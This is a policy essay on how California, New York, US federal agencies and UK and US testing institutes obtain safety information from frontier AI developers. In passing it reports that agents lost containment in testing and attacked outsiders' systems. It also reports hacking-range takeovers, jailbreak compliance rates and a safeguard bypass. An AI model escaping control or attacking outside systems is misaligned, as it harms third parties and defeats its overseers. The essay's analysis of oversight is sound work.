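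California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and in November sued OpenAI. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct that another statute makes unlawful, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. As of early December, Bonta doesn't appear to have sued any company for SB 53's own penalties.

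Bonta probably chose the older laws because they don't depend on whether more than 50 people could have died, and they let a court order changes to how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the hack.

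The complaint also contains some evidence about the filings. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). In a passage of the suit that Boone quotes, Bonta wrote that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". On a quarterly schedule, OpenAI would by then have sent Cal OES about three summaries on internal use, which may have described some of these episodes if testing counts as internal use. But those summaries would have gone to Cal OES rather than the attorney general's office, and the law doesn't clearly allow Cal OES to share them with that office.

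### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to file anything under it yet. The March 2026 amendments took much of the Act's text from California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will run one channel for incident reports and another for confidential summaries about developers' internal use of their models.

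New York's original act had a clear advantage over the final version because it would have let the state's Attorney General obtain a developer's unredacted safety protocol, while the public saw a redacted one, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. New York dropped that right when it revised the act to follow California's law. The legislature's original bill also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts.

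New York's office, however, can adopt regulations to implement the act as needed and reports to the superintendent who heads DFS, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. According to Davis Polk, the office can enforce some of the duties and the Attorney General enforces others. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and a contact person.

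A rule listing what a summary must contain seems well within this authority, since it would only explain a duty the act already imposes. The office could require the names of the models, the tests and their results, and the main uncertainties. That rule alone would make the short summary in the example unlawful in New York. A rule requiring developers to hand over the full assessment would go further, and they might challenge it. The office could reply that the act expressly lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

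The act doesn't explicitly require a company to answer every question the office sends to its contact person. New York can set better questions in advance by rule, but for now it may have no stronger right than California to follow up on a particular answer. DFS has experience turning general authority into detailed requirements. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks and insurers to report certain breaches within 72 hours and to certify each year that they comply. Regulating a few AI developers in the same way would fit how the department already works, but it will need staff who can judge the quality of a safety test.

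A developer covered by both laws will probably write one summary and send it to both states. If New York adopts a demanding rule, Cal OES may receive better summaries even if California changes nothing. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, which gives companies more reason to write one document that satisfies the strictest state.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

Federal law could also end the filings. SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that a valid federal rule preempts it (takes priority over it), or to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company with a secret defence contract might therefore be able to lawfully leave something out of a summary without Cal OES knowing.

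Congress has not overridden the state laws so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, with support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI under consideration as of 4 December would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

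In December 2025, days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, as the National Law Review reported. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among the task force's targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers have to keep filing unless a judge blocks the law or Congress replaces it.

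A First Amendment challenge may be the most serious threat in court. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state had probably violated free speech by requiring online companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The state argued that the reports would be confidential, but the court was not persuaded. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions about its own product. California could answer that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives companies no reason to censor what users read. That difference is substantial, but under the court's reasoning, confidentiality alone does not protect the summaries from a challenge.

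Cal OES and the New York office can each accept a federal standard in place of their own incident reporting if it meets the statutory conditions. In California this applies only to incident reports, so developers would still have to file the quarterly summaries even if a federal agency started to collect something similar.

### The case for light supervision, and the critics' reply

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the July 2025 version of the bill as a way to put the report's "trust, but verify" approach into law.

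Supporters say that because so little is known, writing detailed safety rules now may lock bad methods into law, while waiting for proof may mean people get hurt first. Singer and colleagues argue that disclosure can ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They add that SB 53 leaves the design of safeguards to the companies, which have much of the technical expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also supports holding developers to their own commitments, as these laws do.

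This argument is convincing for the public frameworks. A company could once abandon a safety promise without legal consequences, but now it risks a lawsuit. The Midas Project could make its accusation because the promise was public and anyone could compare it with what OpenAI did.

Critics reply that a company's evidence about its own risks is not very good. Moses complains that the present duties rest mainly on disclosures that developers write themselves, and that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important facts, such as incidents of models going rogue. Moses wants the law to force companies to accept more independent evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Wiener wrote an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety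 testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Pho reports that Wiener called the veto a mistake after the Hugging Face hack.

The critics are right about the confidential summaries. Supporters want the law to produce evidence, but a company can meet its duty with a summary that contains hardly any, and Cal OES can't ask for the rest. Giving Cal OES the right to see the full assessment would not impose a safety standard or slow a release, and it would create little work because the company has already written the assessment. The best objection is that a state office holding detailed accounts of dangerous models would be a target for hackers. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the assessment at the company's office, as the EU may do with model weights.

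California has begun to add mostly optional outside checks. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to have an audit. Moses reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on these laws and to recommend whether to make independent verification mandatory and place auditors inside companies. The recommendations were due on 16 November. A requirement based on them would probably not apply before January 2028, unless two thirds of the legislature vote to pass it as an urgency measure or the state finds another quicker route, such as a budget bill.

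## Compelling answers through general US investigative powers

Cal OES can't demand the assessment behind a two-sentence summary, but other US authorities can. Their powers come from laws against dishonest business practices and laws that protect investors, so an official has to frame a question about AI safety as one about consumers or investors.

### How an FTC demand works

The main tool of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it can issue before filing a lawsuit. The FTC can issue one under Section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act when it has reason to believe that someone may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient doesn't have to be the suspect, so the FTC could also send a demand to a developer's cloud provider or an outside evaluator.

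A demand can require documents, physical objects, written reports, answers to questions and testimony under oath. The FTC can name the people it wants to question, including engineers and chief executives. The AI Office can't do this when it supervises a model. Test logs and internal messages clearly count as documents. A demand for a model's weights would be much more unusual, and section 20 does not clearly entitle the FTC to run its own tests on a developer's computers.

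A commissioner must sign each demand, acting under a resolution of the full Commission. In November 2023 the Commission passed a resolution that covers AI products and services for ten years, so staff don't need a new vote for each AI case. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that might apply, though courts accept fairly broad descriptions.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Suppose the developer in the pathogen example advertised its model as unable to help anyone make a weapon, but its own testers doubted this. The FTC could investigate the advertisement as deceptive, demand the test results and question the testers. If the developer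 had made no such claim, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness, which is harder to prove when nobody has been hurt.

### How a company can resist

A company that objects to a demand must first talk to the FTC's staff, who can narrow it or extend the deadline. Most disputes end there. If the company still objects, it can petition the Commission to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The petition goes to the same commissioners who oversee the investigation, and the FTC publishes it, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file.

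If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges ask whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is definite enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The decision also lets an agency investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. A company can object that a demand is too burdensome, but it has to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its business. If it loses and still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it for every day of delay.

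Companies rarely win these cases, but arguing retaliation has worked. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the agency was probably punishing the group for its reporting. The FTC appealed. A developer that had quarrelled publicly with the administration might try the same argument.

A company can gain time by challenging a demand, even if it loses. If it received a demand on 1 March, it could petition against it by 21 March, and the Commission's rules would give the commissioners until 30 April to decide. A court case could easily add several months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Lying is much riskier than stalling, because knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

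### Studies under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to file reports on their business and practices, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, mainly because of risks to children.

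These studies suit an official who wants to compare several companies and doesn't yet suspect any one of them. But they are slow. The FTC published its staff report on the 2024 study about a year after sending the orders. Section 6(b) doesn't let the FTC question witnesses, and an order to ten or more companies normally needs clearance from the White House budget office. That requirement would hardly matter for frontier AI, since nine orders would cover most of the leading American developers.

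Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC require annual reports. In the 1970s the FTC used this power to collect yearly financial data from hundreds of large manufacturers, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. The FTC could therefore try to make frontier developers report every year on their safety tests. Developers would probably object that consumer protection doesn't extend to such reports, but this power is the most promising way for a federal agency to set up regular reporting without a new law.

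### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC chose the other route after the hacks in the summer of 2026. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September in Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The same article says the investigation began that summer.

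The FTC sent the civil investigative demands on 14 October. In each, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and each was more than 50 pages long, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A 2023 FTC demand to OpenAI, about false statements by ChatGPT and a data leak, was about 20 pages long.

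The FTC might build a case by comparing what a company's marketing materials told customers about safety with what its engineers wrote to each other. However, several incidents involved unreleased models, which no consumer had bought. The FTC could reply that promises about careful testing helped to sell the released models, or that poor containment was unfair to the outsiders whose systems the agents attacked. A judge would examine those arguments closely in a lawsuit, but at the investigative stage the *Morton Salt* test only requires the documents to be relevant to a lawful inquiry.

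On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name, had received similar demands. The agency plans to send demands to more organisations.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Curi reported that Anthropic warned investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Neither company appears to have filed a public petition against the demands, and the FTC had not announced a lawsuit or settlement by early December.

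Outsiders may never learn what the FTC finds. The agency doesn't appear to have announced any result of its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, and public records law doesn't cover documents that companies submit under a civil investigative demand. The FTC can share them with other federal and state enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, so a state attorney general might see them.

### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

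State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and most can demand information before they sue. In California, sections 11180 and following of the Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. As head of the state's Department of Justice, the Attorney General can use these sections to require documents, written answers and testimony.

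In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court adopted much the same test as *Morton Salt*. The Attorney General needs an authorised inquiry and a reasonably specific demand for relevant material, but doesn't need a pending lawsuit or evidence that would justify one. If a company refuses, the Attorney General asks a state court for an order, and disobeying the order is contempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so an investigator there would avoid the difficulties an EU inspector would have in Dublin.

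This power partly makes up for Cal OES's inability to ask follow-up questions. If the Attorney General suspected that a company's quarterly summary was misleading, they could subpoena the full assessment, the assessors' messages and the summary itself. But the Attorney General first needs a reason to suspect the summary, and the few people at Cal OES who can read it may not be free to provide one. That reason is more likely to come from a whistleblower or a public incident.

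Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI also allows discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. States can divide this work, so a state with few lawyers can learn more than it could alone. On the day of the FTC's demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi reported. But discovery is limited to what is relevant to the lawsuit, so a case about children and chatbots may produce nothing about biological weapons.

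### What a listed developer has to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose information even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing. It first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1, describing its business, its finances and the main risks of investing in it. Once its shares are listed, it files annual and interim reports, and prompt notices of certain events. Anyone can read these documents, including officials who have no power to compel disclosure.

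Most of these duties cover only "material" facts, which are those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its models will cause a disaster that destroys the company. The expected loss to shareholders is:

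$1 trillion / 1,000 = $1 billion

That is 0.1% of the company's value, less than many share prices move in a day. The public would hardly consider the same risk small. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that kills a hundred thousand people counts for little more in this calculation than any other event that bankrupts the company. Materiality also depends on the company's size, so a problem that would be material for a company that only develops AI might not be for Alphabet, which also earns money from search and advertising.

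Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows what investors can learn. According to Curi, the company warned in its S-1 that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it also disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it meets if it either observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

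That disclosure is valuable to an official because it concerns models that Anthropic hadn't released, and because Anthropic had strong legal reasons to be accurate. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, or the omission of a required fact, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The possible damages are far larger than California's $1 million penalty. But an official learns only that the company has met a threshold, not what measurements support that statement or what safeguards the company applied, and investors have no right to either.

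The SEC's staff can ask for more by sending comments on a registration statement, and the company has to resolve these before the offering can go ahead. The SEC normally publishes this correspondence at least 20 business days after the review ends or the statement takes effect, so any letters about Anthropic should begin to appear in mid-December. However, the staff are checking whether investors have been told enough, and an investor may not care how well a model conceals its abilities.

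After a developer lists its shares, it can stay silent more easily. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. An SEC rule from 2023 requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers only threats to the company's own systems and data. A developer whose agent broke into somebody else's network might not have to report it under that rule. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the rule.

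### The federal reporting requirement that ended in 2025

The federal government briefly had a reporting requirement designed for frontier AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and gather information about it. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model weights.

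In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this routine. Developers would have told the department every quarter whether they planned to train such a model in the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions, giving them 30 days to answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The rule would have given officials advance notice, which California's law does not provide, and a right to ask for more information.

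The department never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (reproduced in Counsel Stack, *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A later president could try to revive the requirement as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Defense Production Act, which it must do every few years.

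Nothing binding has replaced it. The framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday, but only if the developer agrees.

The administration's tone hardened in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

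A developer might comply anyway, because Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also one of the force's leaders. A company that hid an incident from the force could soon receive another 50-page demand. But the overlap also gives companies a reason to write as little as possible because, as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report helps a regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. In November the force discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Developers would presumably like the same protection, but a promise of immunity would make it harder for the FTC to punish carelessness a report revealed.

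### From an investigation to continuing oversight

An FTC investigation can reach further into a company's records than anything in SB 53, but it covers a particular suspicion and eventually closes. The main exception is a settlement, which in privacy and data security cases often requires the company to accept regular outside assessments for 20 years. The FTC's 2019 order required Facebook to pay a $5 billion penalty, certify its compliance every quarter, and accept an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years.

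The FTC could seek similar terms from OpenAI or Anthropic, with an assessor who checks how the company contains its agents during tests. If the company breached the order, it would face civil penalties, which the FTC usually can't obtain for a first deceptive or unfair practice. Such an order would be the closest thing to continuing supervision that a federal agency could impose on a frontier developer under current law. But it would bind only companies that signed it, and the FTC would first need a case strong enough to make them settle. A developer that had avoided a public incident could operate without an assessor, even if its safeguards were worse.

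## Testing models by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

The FTC can demand the results of a developer's tests, but British and American officials generally need the company's consent to run their own. Two government institutes, UK AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, specialise in this testing.

### Two institutes without a statute

The British government set up its institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it powers, so its staff have no legal right of access to unreleased models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but Parliament hasn't passed any.

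CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created inside NIST after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The institute continued after that order ended, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it was recently renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work use CAISI. NIST writes voluntary standards and has never been a regulator.

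President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came closest to changing this. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

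Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the framework. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so agencies could have longer than thirty days before public release. The order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. The NSA also can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the company provides it.

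The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the agencies in charge have to consult the director of NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make testing compulsory.

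### Who has signed

| Date | Institute | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| February 2025 | UK | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | UK | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | UK | Google DeepMind |
| May 2026 | US | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |

The dates of the agreements don't reliably show when access began. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and signed a memorandum with the British government eight months after that release. When NIST announced the three new American agreements, it also said that CAISI had renegotiated its two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

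The British government publishes its memoranda, which are short and not legally binding. They commit the parties to work together on security research but don't specify which models the institute will get, or when. The public has little more than press notices about the American agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, a four-point plan that includes independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

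### From the first call to the published result

Suppose UK AISI, like the official in the EU example, wants to know whether a forthcoming model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. It first has to learn that the model is coming, normally from the developer. The two sides then negotiate dates, confidentiality and who may see the results. The developer can refuse at this point without giving a reason.

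The institute chooses its own test questions and has good reason to keep them secret. It has less control over which subjects it tests, because a company that doesn't want its model tested for manipulation, for example, can offer access for testing on another subject. Specialists from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives it an advantage over private testers, because a government expert on nuclear weapons can recognise a dangerous answer when the developer's own staff may not be allowed the knowledge needed to do so.

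The developer then supplies a version of the model, usually an early one and often with the safeguards reduced or removed. The developer may keep training the model after the test begins. A finding about the early version is useful evidence about the released one, but somebody has to check whether the changes matter, and only the developer knows what they were.

The institute runs the test, but the company decides how long it has. When UK AISI and its American counterpart published their joint tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they cautioned that limited time and resources had restricted what they could find. The best method for the pathogen question is an uplift study, but recruiting the novices for one could take up a whole 30-day window.

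The institute reports its findings to the company in private, and the company decides what to do about them. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. It also received more than a dozen reports from UK AISI about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

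Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. A developer may summarise the findings in its system card, and it chooses what to include. UK AISI publishes some results itself, especially on hacking. CAISI used to publish results too, but in June 2026 *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

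The administration has been just as secretive about the framework that followed the June order. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not immediately explain what the hacking tests would measure or how the government would report the results. A day later, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and only selected companies would know its contents, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that attended the White House meeting about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Their reaction is understandable, because a company can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen.

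The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What the British tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's published tests of hacking ability are the best evidence of what voluntary access can produce, because it has repeated them on one model after another.

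Some of these tests are short puzzles that each require a particular skill. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level ones. The AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them in spring 2026. But a real attack requires many skills in the right order, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this.

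Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the network, which had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

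The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The difference is large over a year:

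2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Newer models then exceeded even the faster projection. No official could have learned this from one company's system card, because each company uses its own tests and has little reason to compare itself with rivals.

On 1 December 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is another simulated company network. Its builders had hardened it and had not deliberately planted any way to break in, so the models had to do original security research to find one. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run that they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it.

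GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. If the average was close to that, trying 100 such networks would cost roughly $17,000, which a small criminal group could afford. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The error probably matters more to whether the models could have got in from outside than to what they did once inside. The safeguards were also off, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the released product to do.

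### What CAISI has found

CAISI has published less, and its best-known public evaluation did not require an agreement. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. An agency can test any open-weight model this way, but only after its release.

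On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other companies' models.

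Anthropic trained a better filter, which by the company's figures blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly blocked some ordinary programming work. Anthropic told SecurityBrief US that CAISI had tested both the old and the new protections and thought highly of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies to one technique. CAISI may well have better numbers and a view on other techniques, but the public knows its opinion only through Anthropic, whose product it was testing. Anthropic would have had little reason to mention a more critical opinion.

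### Late tests and missing tests

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their next models before release. Politico found in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had given the British institute some of this access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given any. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the institute about two months later, roughly half a year after the summit.

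The best-documented dispute is over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published a short document on its safety about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments that it and other developers had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. One commitment was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. Google didn't say in its first documents whether UK AISI had tested the model.

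Google had described the March version as experimental and said it would publish the full documentation when it made the model generally available. After the letter, a spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. The spokesperson said Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

That answer didn't include the date the institute got the model. A test in April would not have protected people who used the model in March. Calling a release experimental is also a weak excuse when the public can already use it. Still, the letter doesn't prove that Google released the model untested, since Google had tested it internally and the complaint was mainly about what Google disclosed. If a public agreement had specified when access begins, the parliamentarians could have checked the timing themselves.

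### Acting on a finding

Neither institute can delay a release or order a fix, however serious its findings are. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before UK AISI published its Zero Energy results. UK AISI could warn the company, other parts of government and the public, but OpenAI decided which customers could use the model and with which safeguards.

The Fable 5 order shows that another part of the US government can act. Its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often done this with chips for China, but never before on this scale for an AI model. They published neither the Fable 5 order nor their reasons for it.

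This is an imprecise tool for AI safety. It can cut off foreigners' access to a model, and in this case it cut off everyone's, but it doesn't entitle officials to test the model. It also treats a foreign engineer in California as a greater risk than an American criminal. Even so, it gave Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate. The company afterwards made four commitments to the government, including access to its models for evaluation before release, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

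When a company offers access after losing its newest products for 18 days, that access is voluntary only in a narrow sense. Even before the order against Anthropic, Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the June framework as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. A developer that declines a test can't know whether the government will take further action.

### Would compulsion get officials more?

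Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that companies will show a trusted partner things they would not show an inspector. Engineers who work directly with government testers can explain an odd result in minutes or supply an unfinished safeguard to see whether it breaks. If the findings could lead to a fine, lawyers would review every answer first. Companies also receive benefits such as free testing by specialists and, in the United States, the benefit of classified knowledge.

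Good evidence supports part of this. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the European Commission had not announced any under Article 92 by early December. The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent also fits what supporters would predict. But the Commission had held its power for only four months by then, so comparing the numbers isn't quite fair. On paper, the Commission can also get deeper access to models, since the published accounts of voluntary tests mostly describe access to models with fewer safeguards rather than to the weights.

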